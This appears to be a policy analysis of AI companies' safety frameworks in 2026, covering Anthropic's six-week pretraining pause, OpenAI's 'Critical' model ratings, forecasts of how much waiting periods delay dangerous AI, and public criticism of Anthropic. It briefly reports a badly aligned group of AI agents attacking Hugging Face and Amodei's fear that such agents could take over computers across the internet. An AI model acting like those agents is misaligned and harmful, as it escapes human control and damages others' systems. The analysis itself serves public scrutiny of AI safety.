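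Before letting staff widely use an early version of the same model, Anthropic also spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It had never done this before, and said it did so because of early signs that the model would be very capable.

Anthropic released a later model in two forms. According to Anthropic, Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic waited for safeguards before giving the public access, as an if-then commitment would require, although no written commitment applied. It may have learned this approach from years of working under its framework, or it may have acted as any cautious company would with such a model.

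### OpenAI's "Critical" models

OpenAI's framework did require safeguards for Astra, because models rated "Critical" need them even during development. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026, then gave both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra this rating for cybersecurity and released them. The rating therefore does not ban release, but it requires safeguards that OpenAI's own leaders judge sufficient.

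The written threshold was probably not the main reason for the pause, since almost any company would have stopped to check its next model after the Hugging Face attack the month before. The rating is better evidence that OpenAI takes its framework seriously. A company that wanted the framework only for show would have avoided giving its highest danger rating to a product it meant to sell, especially when the rating was its own judgement. But OpenAI would have found it hard to give a much lower rating so soon after the attack.

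### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

The attack also led Amodei (2026) to call for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote in September that AI was drastically speeding up the development of its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over computers across the internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But the only step Anthropic committed to take alone was giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

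Anthropic went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law to control the pace of AI and announced voluntary measures by the company. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post (StanislavKrym, 2026), quotes the reason for the delay, which was that the next generation of models would need "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

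Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage about this pause and another in which Amodei says the company had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

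This pause came nine months after Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. The policy then in force allowed the pause but did not clearly require it. Anthropic's promise to delay if it was clearly ahead did not seem to apply, since Amodei described a close race.

The policy may still have contributed to the delay. Meeting the AI research threshold had obliged Anthropic to do more work on security and on testing its models' goals, and Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's automated system for finding ways around its filters may also have shown that the filters were too weak for more capable models. In the passages that StanislavKrym and Johnson quote, Amodei mentions neither the threshold nor the automated system.

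Because no written rule required the pause, outsiders can't tell what should end it. Under the 2023 commitment, Anthropic would have had to wait until it could follow the safety procedures for the model's level. In 2026 it could decide for itself when it had made enough progress. Johnson reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. AI companies alternate between pretraining new models and improving existing ones, so Anthropic might not have planned any pretraining for those weeks. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were faking the pause, somebody inside the company would probably expose it. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic, and they could answer the question if they can see the training schedule and publish what they find.

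### How much time the delay gains

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Two other measures have larger effects. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all companies. The project's median estimates are as follows:

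| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

For these figures, the project assumes that companies keep up the waiting period for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. For the longer waiting period, it also assumes that the waiting starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

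In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that during each wait researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The delay to pretraining probably has such a small effect because Anthropic likewise continued its other research.

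A six-week delay could be a substantial sacrifice, as Amodei says, even if it hardly postpones the danger, as the AI Futures Project says. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it while the rest of the industry kept working. The forecast also leaves out one of Anthropic's aims for the delay, which was to improve security. If better security prevents the theft of the next model's weights, the delay was useful even if the model becomes dangerous on almost the same date.

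None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that waiting 14 days per generation would add only 84 days, even if six generations of models remain before people lose control of AI and all progress stops during each wait. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay as long as it can, whatever its competitors do. Amodei replies to such arguments that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

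### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, 12 days before Amodei's second essay, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

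Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the center's announcement criticises Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic did drop them, but the word "quietly" is unfair because the company published its February rewrite with a long explanation. The signers include AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Their agreement shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but the statement contains no new evidence about how the company makes decisions.

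The November pause partly answers the criticism, since it shows that Anthropic could still hold back a model without a promise to do so. But it does not replace the commitment that critics say the public lost in February, which employees and outsiders could quote against the company when it wanted to go ahead. The pause is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

### Other reasons for restraint

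In his reply to the critic, Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money over the previous year, including its strong biological safeguards, the delay to Mythos, the dispute with the Defense Department, its support for California's SB 53 and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Of these, only the biological safeguards clearly followed from the company's safety framework. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly but thinks that other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of them.

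Law is one such consideration. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). After that, every AI company had reason to fear another order. By November the companies also expected new legislation, because a backlash against AI had helped shape the midterm elections and the leader of the House Democrats had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Anthropic may have wanted to show that the rules it was proposing were practical. But legal considerations do not explain the ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025, which Anthropic introduced four months before California adopted SB 53.

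Anthropic's interest in serving its customers explains the Mythos decision fairly well. The companies that received the model could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws, and large software companies are valuable partners for Anthropic. In the dispute with the Defense Department, however, the customer wanted fewer restrictions.

Reputation is harder to separate from the frameworks, because a public promise works partly through the embarrassment of breaking it. Amodei uses this kind of pressure when a new recruit has chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that recruits may name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. Either way, a company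 can gain a good reputation from careful conduct without a written framework.

The November announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion from investors. Nolan writes that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That makes it harder to treat the delay as a sacrifice, although the rise may have had other causes. Rumours had spread over the previous weekend, which Anthropic did not confirm, that it had found a way to use AI to break encryption.

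Competition normally works against restraint, as *Pacing the Frontier* warned. Competitive pressure may have eased a little by November. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, and Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call in September.

Even so, Anthropic paused for six weeks without a promise from any other company to do the same, though nine months earlier, in February, it had argued against pausing alone. It evidently considered a six-week pause acceptable, which weakens its February argument against short pauses. It might still have refused to pause for six months, which its old commitment could have required if the safeguards had taken that long.
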